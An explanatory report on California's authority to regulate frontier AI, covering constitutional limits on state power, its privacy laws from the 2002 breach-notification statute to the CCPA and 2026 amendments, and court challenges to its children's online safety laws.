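# California as a regulator of frontier AI: its privacy and child-safety precedents and the limits of state power

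## What power a state has over a national industry

California is home to most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and it has passed more laws about AI than any other US state. It came to the subject through its earlier laws on personal data and children's online safety. Its statute on the most capable AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. As of September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework for AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

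A few states are writing rules for companies whose customers live all over the world. The US Constitution leaves them broad power to do so, within federal limits that courts enforce.

### The police power and its limits

American lawyers call a state's general authority to make law the "police power". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) describes it as inherent in state governments and covering laws for the health, safety and welfare of their citizens. The Tenth Amendment reserves it to the states. Congress has no equivalent and must base each statute on a power listed in the Constitution, such as taxing, spending or regulating interstate commerce, although courts have read those powers broadly.

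A state legislature thus does not need a special grant of authority to regulate a new technology. The law professor David Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that most AI rules fall comfortably within the police power, and that Congress's failure to act does not reduce that power. State and federal rules often overlap, as they do for food, drugs, pollution and workplaces, and the LSU Law Center's *The Police Power* notes that courts will usually enforce whichever law is stricter.

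Federal law can still push a state law aside. Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases by how the conflict arises:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives the example of airlines, whose prices, routes and services Congress put beyond the reach of the states.
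- Field preemption: federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer no room for state rules. Nuclear safety is one such field.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey the state and federal rules at once, or the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

In every case courts look for what Congress intended, starting with the text. Where the text is unclear, they have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it stopped applying it to statutes with an express preemption clause. Rubenstein doubts that the presumption will give clear answers about the most powerful AI models, because protecting residents is a core job of a state but rules for those models also affect national interests. He is more certain that only binding law can preempt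 state law, which rules out voluntary federal guidance and, generally, executive orders.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from that grant a limit on the states themselves, called the dormant commerce clause. It applies even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to protect its own. It also may not burden interstate commerce to a degree "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits, a standard called the *Pike* test after a 1970 case.

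The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by farmers against California's Proposition 12. The law, which 63 percent of the state's voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in California of pork from pigs that were kept in very tight confinement or born to mothers that were. Californians import almost all their pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. But the farmers conceded that the law treated Californian producers no better than others, and the Court refused to adopt a near-automatic ban on state laws that affect commerce elsewhere, since virtually all state laws do.

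The *Pike* test survived, though the justices split over it. Three thought that no court could weigh a moral benefit to Californians against a financial cost to farmers in other states. Five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett held both views and voted to uphold the dismissal because of the first. A state law that imposed large costs across the country for a small, measurable local gain would therefore be more vulnerable than Proposition 12 was.

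The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may matter more for AI than either of these doctrines. Chatbots produce text, and many of California's rules for AI companies require them to publish information. The amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. How much it restricts them depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes the three levels. Strict scrutiny covers laws that target speech for its content. The state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. Intermediate scrutiny covers laws that burden speech only incidentally or without regard to content. The state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.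 Rational-basis review covers laws that reach only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, and courts uphold these laws on any conceivable reasonable ground.

That case shows how much the outcome can depend on the level of scrutiny. Texas had required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults, and the industry brought a facial challenge, which asks courts to strike down a law as a whole. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case proceeds. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the injunction. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and sided with Texas. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the standard as even less uniform for laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only as a side effect, and many AI rules could plausibly fall into that group.

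The last federal limit is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to help the internet grow. It protects online platforms from being treated as the publisher or speaker of what other people post, and it expressly preempts inconsistent state laws. Courts disagree about how far the protection reaches when a platform's own software chooses what users see. According to Rubenstein, one federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok could be liable for recommending a dangerous video, while others, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have treated such software as a neutral tool. Text written by an AI model is a harder case because it is unclear whether anyone other than the company supplied it. Courts had not decided that question when Rubenstein wrote in 2025.

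### How California makes rules

Most of California's AI rules begin as bills, which the Assembly and the Senate must pass before the governor signs or vetoes them. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators almost never try, so the governor has strong influence over which bills become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, in September 2024, and signed the milder SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

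Voters can also pass laws directly. If supporters of a proposal collect enough signatures, it goes on the statewide ballot as an initiative and becomes law if a majority approves. Proposition 12 took this route. The Legislature cannot amend such a law without voter approval unless the initiative permits it. Backers can withdraw an initiative before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it if the Legislature passes an acceptable bill.

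An executive order directs state agencies and places no new duties on private companies. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, gave one agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety with the state's approval. The Legislature had already ordered the agency to write the criteria, so Newsom was speeding up work that existing law required. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on possible new laws, including a mandatory "kill switch" for the most powerful models. Only the Legislature or the voters could turn that advice into an obligation.

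The criteria are an example of another common kind of rulemaking, in which legislators set a principle in a statute and leave the details to an agency. The agency's regulations then bind companies much as the statute does. An agency cannot exceed the authority the statute gives it, and companies that dislike a regulation often sue, claiming that the agency has done so.

A state can also make rules through enforcement. California's Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, can sue companies on the state's behalf. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaking the law's safety and reporting requirements. Other California statutes include a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue directly, and SB 53 itself allows lawsuits over its protections for employees who report dangers.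 The Attorney General can also bring cases under general consumer-protection laws that predate AI, and a settlement in one of them can change a company's conduct without a new statute.

### Why California has more leverage than other states

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Few companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

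Many of the companies that meet them, or might soon, are in California. According to Newsom's September 2026 order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there. The California Governor's Office (2025) gave the same figure in March 2025 and 33 that December, so the number varies slightly with each ranking. These counts come from an office that likes to promote the state, but independent measures also show a concentration there, though a less dramatic one. The business magazine Site Selection reported that the San Francisco and Silicon Valley areas had 34 percent of AI patents and 31 percent of the private AI startups founded after 2014.

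Most of California's AI laws apply to companies that serve people in the state, wherever those companies have their offices (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). One of these laws, SB 942, covers generative systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. Any state could write a law this way. But a company that objects to a small state's rules can stop serving that state and lose little revenue, and legislators there know it.

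Leaving California is harder than leaving a smaller state. California has the largest economy in the country, and a developer that withdrew its product would still have its headquarters, engineers and managers there. State employment law protects those people if they report a danger. Inspectors can visit the offices, and one idea that Newsom's order put up for study would require large developers to host outside evaluators on site. A smaller state can regulate an AI product where residents use it, but California can also regulate much of the work that produces it. A company can still escape regulation of that work by moving, which puts an economic limit on what the state can demand.

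### The California effect

A strict rule in a large market often spreads beyond it. This is known as the California effect, after a chapter title in the political scientist David Vogel's *Trading up* (1995). The geographers Eric Neumayer and Richard Perkins define it as the hypothesis that economic integration raises standards toward those of the stricter jurisdictions. In a test on cars, they found that developing countries that exported more vehicles and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. This is only a correlation, but it is what the hypothesis predicts.

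The usual explanation for how one state's rule becomes national is cost. A manufacturer can build a separate version for that state or build everything to the strict rule. When separate versions cost more than compliance, the strict rule applies nationwide in practice, without any vote outside the state. Pork producers can keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. An AI developer has less to separate because it trains a model once and serves it to everyone, and a safety document it posts online for California can be read in any state. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to spread more easily than rules about how a product treats a particular user, such as age checks, which a company can apply by location.

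Rules also spread when other legislatures copy them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act differed markedly from SB 53 when the governor signed it in December 2025, but an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with the Californian law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this a fast example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. However, *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (Maclachlan, 2025) reported that other states were borrowing California's principles but declining to adopt its laws wholesale.

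The effect depends on federal tolerance, even in the car industry, where scholars have studied it most closely. The Clean Air Act sharply limits what states can do about emissions from new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Rubenstein observes that the strictest state's law may become the national standard in practice, and that states that push too far may prompt Congress to step in where milder laws would not have.

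California's record as a regulator of AI raises two questions. The first is which of the methods it developed for personal data and for children online carried over to chatbots and then to frontier models, and what changed along the way. The second is where a single state's power stops, whether because a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or companies leave.

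## 2002 to 2026: privacy law, and how one state's rules became national practice

Californians added a right to privacy to their state constitution in 1972. In 2002 the Legislature began imposing specific duties on companies that keep personal data on computers. By 2020 the state had four regulatory tools: mandatory incident reports, published policies that bind the company, individual rights with a penalty for each violation, and a specialized agency. Every other state copied the reporting requirement, but none had created a similar agency by the end of 2025. Congress considered but did not pass two bills that would have overridden most of this body of law.

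### Breach notification (2002)

SB 1386, which Governor Gray Davis signed in September 2002, was the first state law to require organizations to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Legislators were responding to identity theft, which accounted for 1,932 cases at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department in 2000, more than double the number a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) covers state agencies and anyone who does business in California and owns computerized personal information. If an unauthorized person has obtained that information, or probably has, the organization must notify every affected Californian "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay".

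The law defined personal information narrowly, as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity number, or a financial account number with its access code. Encrypted data did not count. An organization facing notification costs above $250,000, or more than 500,000 people to notify, could send emails, post a notice on its website and alert the major media instead. Injured customers could sue for damages.

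The final bill passed 78–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate, according to Plural's legislative record, *SB 1386* (2002). The mutual fund industry objected through the Investment Company Institute, which predicted in *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002), a letter to the bill's author, that the law would not reduce or prevent identity theft.

California's duty to notify depends on where the consumer lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' records has to tell them. This rule led other states to pass similar laws in 2005. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that collected and sold personal data, had mistakenly given criminals access to about 145,000 people's records. At first it notified only the 35,000 who lived in California, because no other state required notice, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). Attorneys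 general from 19 states pressed the company until it agreed to notify everyone. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reported that 22 states passed breach laws that year. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) noted that most state laws followed California's model. Alabama became the last state to adopt a breach law, in 2018.

Researchers disagree about how well these laws work. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used half-yearly counts of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. Because states had adopted the laws at different times, they could estimate how complaints changed when a state adopted one, controlling for lasting differences between states and for changes over time that affected all of them. They estimated that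 adoption reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The data are weak because victims report their own cases and often cannot identify the source. In a survey the paper cites, 56 percent of victims did not know how the theft had happened.

Later studies reached different conclusions about breach notification laws. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later fall in the misuse of stolen data. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that the effect depended on what the law required. Basic notification laws cut identity theft reports by roughly 3 to 5 percent, while laws that also required companies to notify state regulators cut them by about 10 percent. Reports rose by about 5 percent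 where companies had to send notices even about breaches they judged to be low-risk.

Legislators had also hoped that the fear of losing customers would make companies improve their security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, a home improvement chain that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Angry customers could switch more easily if a competitor was nearby, so the study compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 stores that were farther from one. It found no evidence of lost sales in about ten weeks after the disclosure, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of 15 percent.

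Kesari's result suggests that an incident report is most useful when it goes to an official who can act on it. California has required companies to notify the Attorney General of larger breaches since 2012, and SB 53 now sends reports of AI incidents to a state office. A vague deadline weakened the breach law for two decades. In 2025 the Legislature passed SB 446, which set a 30-day limit. Only about 10 percent of California notices from 2020 to 2025 for which both dates are known would have met that limit, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

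### Privacy policies (2003)

The California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 requires operators of commercial websites that collect personal information about Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties the operator may share it with. The California Attorney General's Office summarizes the duties to post and follow a policy in *Making Your Privacy Practices Public*, a guide for companies.

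The act lets companies treat data almost however they choose, but a company that departs from its published policy breaks the law even if the practice itself would otherwise have been legal. An operator without a policy violates the act only if it still has none 30 days after being notified, according to the statutory text in Justia's *2007 California Business and Professions Code Chapter 22. Internet Privacy Requirements* (2007). A 2013 amendment also requires operators to disclose how their sites respond to browser signals that ask them not to track the user.

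Few states copied this law. Delaware and Nevada passed close equivalents, but most states had little reason to, because California's law already covered most of the sites their residents used. WilmerHale's *California Requires Online Privacy Policies, Prompting Changes to Websites* told the firm's clients that the act applies to any business whose website reaches consumers in California, wherever the business is. A policy posted for Californians is also visible to everyone else. Pressure from the FTC had already led many companies to post privacy policies, but California's law made this common practice a legal duty for nearly every commercial site in the country.

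### How an initiative produced the 2018 act

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a privacy measure for the November 2018 ballot. His campaign needed 365,880 signatures and submitted more than 600,000. Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies paid for a campaign against the measure.

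Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative from the 2018 ballot if the Legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawal. On 21 June legislators replaced the text of AB 375, a stalled bill about internet providers, with a general privacy law. Both houses passed it with no votes against on 28 June. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

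Technology companies disliked the bill but did not try to stop it, because they expected the initiative to pass and thought it would be worse. The initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation, whereas the bill allowed private lawsuits only after certain data breaches. Legislators would also have needed a supermajority to amend the initiative but only a simple majority to amend the bill. Because the bill would not take effect until January 2020, the industry had 18 months to lobby for changes.

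The CCPA gave Californians the right to know what personal information a business holds about them, to have the business delete it, and to stop the business from selling it. It applied only to for-profit businesses that met at least one of three tests:

- annual revenue above $25 million;
- personal information on 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices;
- at least half of annual revenue from selling personal information.

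These thresholds exempted most small firms, and SB 53 later used a much higher revenue threshold for the same purpose. The Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. After a breach caused by poor security, consumers could sue for $100 to $750 each without proving a financial loss.

A fine on the carmaker Honda shows how the penalties work. In March 2025 California's privacy agency, which voters had created, fined the company's American arm $632,500. Honda had made 119 people give more information than necessary to exercise their rights, wrongly refused the requests of 20 others, and made 14 people confirm personally that someone else could act for them. The fine for these violations was $2,500 for each of the 153 people, or $382,500. The other $250,000 covered faults such as a cookie menu that made refusing harder than accepting. If the agency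 had proved intent, the maximum for the 153 people would have been $7,500 each, or $1,147,500.

Honda's fine was trivial for a company of its size because the formula is based on the number of violations, not on revenue. Under the same formula, a business that ignored 100,000 deletion requests could be fined up to $250 million, or $750 million if the violations were intentional. Such penalties can deter companies from mistreating large numbers of people, but they give little protection against a single act that does enormous harm.

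### Proposition 24 and a dedicated agency

After business groups lobbied in 2019 to weaken the CCPA, Mactaggart went back to the voters with Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which passed in November 2020 with about 56 percent of the vote. It added rights to correct personal information and to limit the use of sensitive information, such as precise location or health data. It also raised the law's threshold from 50,000 consumers to 100,000 and stopped counting devices, which exempted some smaller businesses.

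The measure's larger effects were on who enforces the law and who can change it. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now also known as CalPrivacy, with a five-member board and at least $10 million a year in state funding. The governor appoints two members, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. The agency writes regulations, audits businesses and imposes fines, while the Attorney General can still sue. Under the 2018 act, the Attorney General's office had done all of this work alongside its many other duties.

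Proposition 24 also limited the Legislature's power to amend the privacy law. A simple majority can do so only if the amendment is consistent with the measure's purpose and furthers it. The Legislature can therefore strengthen consumers' rights by an ordinary vote, but a court could strike down a bill that weakens them unless voters approve it. This protection is limited because the measure also requires the state to consider effects on business and innovation, and lawyers can argue over what furthers its purpose. Federal law can still override an initiative.

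### Rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and audits

Proposition 24 ordered the new agency to write regulations on three subjects that the 2018 act had barely touched. The work began in early 2023, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *CPPA Board Approves New Rules on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, and the agency formally proposed the regulations in November 2024. It revised them heavily the next spring. The board adopted the final version on 24 July 2025 by a vote of 5–0, the state office that reviews regulations approved it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have longer to meet some of the duties:

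- Automated decision-making: by 1 January 2027, a business that lets software make important decisions about people must tell them beforehand, explain the decision on request, and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.
- Risk assessments: a business must weigh the privacy risks of certain activities, such as selling personal information, against the benefits. It must do so before it starts a new activity and by the end of 2027 for existing ones. From April 2028 it must report to the agency that it has done the work.
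- Cybersecurity audits: businesses whose data processing poses a significant security risk need an independent audit every year. Those with more than $100 million in revenue must certify their first audit by April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and smaller ones by April 2030.

The early drafts reached much further, covering software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which could have included a score that a manager consulted. The final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise. The agency also dropped the opt-out from profiling for targeted advertising, and shortened the list of important decisions to those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.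 An early draft of the risk assessment rules banned any processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits, but the final text turned this ban into a "goal" of the assessment.

Much of the pressure to narrow the rules came from inside the state. Business groups complained about the cost, and Newsom warned the agency in an April 2025 letter that the rules could harm innovation. Mactaggart, by then a board member, had voted against advancing the 2024 draft because he thought it was too broad. The agency may also have wanted to avoid a lawsuit over whether a privacy agency has the authority to regulate AI in general. The narrower rules were easier to defend in court, but they leave out many systems that influence a decision without making it.

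### Copies in other states

The 2018 act was the country's first comprehensive state privacy law (MultiState, 2024). By the end of 2025, 18 other states had passed one, or 19 counting Florida's, which applies mainly to very large companies. Virginia came second, in 2021, and most later states started from its text. The Virginia model gives residents similar rights to see, correct and delete their data. Unlike California's law, it requires consent before a business processes sensitive data and leaves enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. None of the other states created a dedicated agency, and none let consumers sue over privacy violations in general.

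The less a California privacy measure cost companies and the state, the more widely other states copied it. Every state has adopted breach notice requirements, which are cheap to impose. More than a third have adopted individual privacy rights, usually in a form that businesses found easier to accept. A dedicated privacy agency needs its own budget and staff, and other legislatures have preferred to rely on existing offices.

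Some companies extended California's rules to customers elsewhere without waiting for other legislatures. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would offer the CCPA's core rights to all its customers in the United States. Many others limited the rights to Californians and asked users where they lived, since a business can sort deletion requests by state at little cost.

California has also copied other states. Its 2018 act let people delete only the information that a business had collected from them, while several later state laws also covered information from other sources. When California closed this gap in 2026, its privacy agency said the change would align the state with Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey, according to Mondaq's *California Closes The Third-Party Data Gap In The CCPA Right To Delete* (2026).

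### Why the federal privacy bills failed

Congress had already overridden one California privacy rule, a strict 2003 law against unsolicited email, which it replaced with a weaker federal law before the state law took effect. After the ChoicePoint breach, data brokers asked for a federal notification law. TeachPrivacy, a website on privacy law, argued that the brokers wanted to preempt stronger state rules. Their proposal would have required a company to notify people only if it found a "significant risk" of identity theft, which few companies would want to admit. Congress did not pass a general breach law, so the state laws remained.

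The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passing. In July 2022 a House committee approved it 53 to 2, and both votes against came from California Democrats. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed, banned discriminatory uses of data, and allowed some private lawsuits. In return, it would have preempted most state privacy laws. Its sponsors made concessions to California, including letting the state's privacy agency enforce the federal law and preserving Californians' right to sue over data breaches.

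Supporters could fairly say that the bill protected Californians better than their own law in several ways. California officials objected that it would stop the state from adopting stricter rules in response to new technologies. They also objected that Congress could later weaken the federal law, whereas Proposition 24 stops the Legislature from weakening California's. They wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Businesses and most Republicans wanted a single national standard and saw little point in a federal law that still let each state write its own. That September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law, and she did not bring it to a vote. The bill also faced opposition in the Senate from Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible committee and thought its enforcement provisions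 were too weak.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released a joint draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It too would have preempted most state privacy laws, and CalPrivacy opposed it on the same grounds as in 2022, but disputes over other provisions stopped it. House Republican leaders objected to its private right of action, and civil rights groups withdrew their support when the drafters removed the ban on discriminatory uses of data. The committee canceled its vote in June, minutes before the meeting was to start.

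California's opposition was probably decisive in 2022, when the bill had overwhelming support in committee and the Speaker was from California. The 2024 bill would have been in trouble even with the state's support. Evidence on breach laws gives some support to California's position. Kesari recommends that any federal breach law set a minimum standard, because the most effective provisions came from states experimenting with stricter ones.

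### The 2026 amendments and a veto

Few Californians use their privacy rights. Less than 1 percent had exercised them with the major data brokers, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Legislators have therefore tried to let one request reach many companies. The Delete Act of 2023 ordered the privacy agency to build a website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where a resident can ask every registered data broker at once to delete their information. It opened to the public in January 2026. A broker that ignores a request owes $200 per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days would cost $6 million. AB 566, which takes effect in January 2027, will require browsers to offer a setting that sends every site the user visits an instruction not to sell their data.

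Newsom signed two more privacy bills on 27 September 2026. SB 923 extends the right to delete to information that a business collected "from or about" a consumer, including data it bought from others. The business may keep a minimal record so that the data do not reappear in its next purchase. The bill passed the Senate 31–0 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 883 requires data brokers to check DROP every 30 days and process each request within 30 days, both down from 45, according to Hunton's *California Amends Data Broker Law* (2026). Judges and elected officials get stronger protection, including punitive damages if a broker willfully ignores them.

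Newsom also signed SB 690, which reduced privacy enforcement. It ended private lawsuits over website tracking under one part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that lets plaintiffs claim $5,000 per violation. The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that plaintiffs had filed more than 4,700 digital wiretapping lawsuits since 2022, about two-thirds of them under that part of the law. The Legislature was free to weaken the 1967 law because Proposition 24 restricts amendments to the CCPA but does not cover the older statute.

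AB 1542 would have gone furthest. It banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information with third parties, even when the consumer agreed, with a narrow exception for credit reporting agencies. The Assembly passed it in May by 42 votes to 19, one more than the 41 it needed. The Network Advertising Initiative, an online advertising trade group, asked for a veto in its letter *AB 1542* (2026), objecting that the ban would override people's consent. Newsom vetoed the bill. He supported its aim but called the ban "a step too far", according to Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026), and questioned the effects of removing consumers from the decision. He also said the state budget did not cover the cost.

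He had given a similar reason in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required businesses to get consent before selling or sharing minors' data. In his *AB 1949 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the bill would "fundamentally alter the structure of the CCPA". Under that structure, businesses can sell an adult's sensitive information until the person tells them to stop.

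## 2022 to 2026: children's online safety laws and what the courts allowed

In 2022 the Legislature departed from the opt-out model of its privacy law and required companies to protect people under 18 by default. Technology companies challenged that law in court before it took effect, and they have also challenged two later laws on social media feeds. So far the courts have let California restrict children's personalized feeds, but have blocked it from making companies judge which content is harmful and from punishing harms that the law does not define.

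### The design code of 2022

The Legislature unanimously passed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which was modeled on a British code. Federal law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but the California act protected everyone under 18. It applied to businesses covered by the state's main privacy law if their online services showed any of six signs that children were likely to use them. These signs included company research showing that many users were children, advertising aimed at children, and games or cartoons that appeal to them.

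The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that later replaced the act, sets out the main duties:

- Impact assessments: before launching a service, a business had to write a report on how it could harm children, and then review the report every two years. The report had to cover harmful content, dangerous contacts, targeted advertising and features that prolong use, such as autoplay. The business also had to plan how to reduce each risk it found, and give the report to the Attorney General on request.
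- Age estimation: a business had to estimate users' ages, with a degree of certainty that matched the risks of its data practices, or give every user the protections meant for children.
- Default settings: children's accounts had to start with a high level of privacy unless the business had a compelling reason to think another setting was in children's best interests.
- Data use: a business could not use a child's information in ways it had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The act also limited profiling and "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

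Only the Attorney General could sue. The maximum penalty was $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A business could avoid liability by fixing the problem within 90 days of a warning.

### Why the impact assessments counted as speech

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2022 (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). In September 2023 Beth Labson Freeman, a federal trial judge in San Jose, issued a preliminary injunction against the whole act. She assumed that the intermediate test for commercial speech applied, and found that the provisions NetChoice challenged would probably fail even that test. She also thought the rest of the act could not stand without them.

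In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the injunction but kept the block on the impact assessments. The state had argued that the assessments concerned companies' data practices, not content. The judges disagreed because the statute required companies to answer questions such as whether a service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. To answer, a company had to decide which lawful material was bad for children, put that opinion in a report that the state could demand, and plan how to reduce children's exposure to the material. The law thus compelled companies to speak on a contested subject and pressed them to restrict what children could see.

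The court applied strict scrutiny, and the assessments failed because the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters. The problem was the same for every business the act covered, so NetChoice could win on this point even in a facial challenge. The court suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. That suggestion matters for later laws that require AI companies to publish risk assessments.

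### *Moody* and the second injunction

The Supreme Court had changed the rules for such lawsuits a few weeks earlier. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the most obvious applications, such as Facebook's main feed. In a facial challenge under the First Amendment, a court must first determine everything the law regulates and whom it regulates, then decide which applications are unconstitutional. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

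The majority in *Moody* also said that the First Amendment protects a platform that selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether the same is true of a feed that only responds to a user's behavior.

NetChoice returned to Judge Freeman with a broader theory. To find out whether the design code applied to it, a company might have to examine its own games, cartoons or music. NetChoice argued that the code therefore singled out speech by its content, and so every duty in it had to pass strict scrutiny. Freeman agreed in March 2025 and blocked the whole act again. As a fallback, she blocked seven provisions individually.

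A year later the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reversed much of her order. The judges noted that a company could meet the definition because of who used its service, whatever its content. If children used Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo, the code would apply to those services just as it would to a video platform. NetChoice had not shown how many such services the code covered, so the court could not weigh the law's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones. The judges acknowledged that collecting this evidence might be unrealistic, but said NetChoice had chosen the harder route instead of suing on behalf of particular members over the law's effect on them (an as-applied challenge).

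The court also lifted the injunction against the age-estimation provision. NetChoice relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. Those checks required government identification or data such as transaction records, and the Supreme Court accepted that they placed an incidental burden on adults. The Ninth Circuit thought the case helped NetChoice little, because California's code did not make proof of age a condition of seeing anything, and a company could avoid estimating ages by giving all users the privacy protections meant for children. The state had also presented evidence that some methods of estimating age require no new data.

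*Paxton* gives California only limited support because it concerned material that was obscene for minors, which Texas could lawfully keep from them. Teenagers have a right to receive most of the speech they see on social media, so a state that used age checks to block that speech would have to justify the blocking as well as the checks.

California lost on the code's limits on data use and dark patterns because the court found them too vague. A law must give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts enforce this requirement more strictly when speech is involved. The judges said "materially detrimental" could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. The wording also referred to a single child, so a service with millions of young users might break the law if any one of them reacted badly. The state said "best interests of children" had a settled meaning in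 family law. But a family court applies that standard to one child after hearing evidence about them, while a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

Both sides could claim success. NetChoice tells its supporters that the court found most of the code unconstitutional, a claim based on the provisions it had challenged. The ruling also revived the parts NetChoice had not challenged. Judge Freeman must still decide whether those parts can stand without the 90-day grace period, which the courts blocked along with the impact assessments in 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the code might stay unenforced for some time, because the state had agreed to a temporary pause when NetChoice renewed its challenge in 2024.

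The courts have hardly tested the other limits on state power in this case. NetChoice also argued that federal law preempted the code and that it violated the dormant commerce clause. Freeman found these claims unlikely to succeed in 2025, partly because neither side had argued them in enough detail.

### SB 976 and personalized feeds

The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer. It allows a list of posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow.

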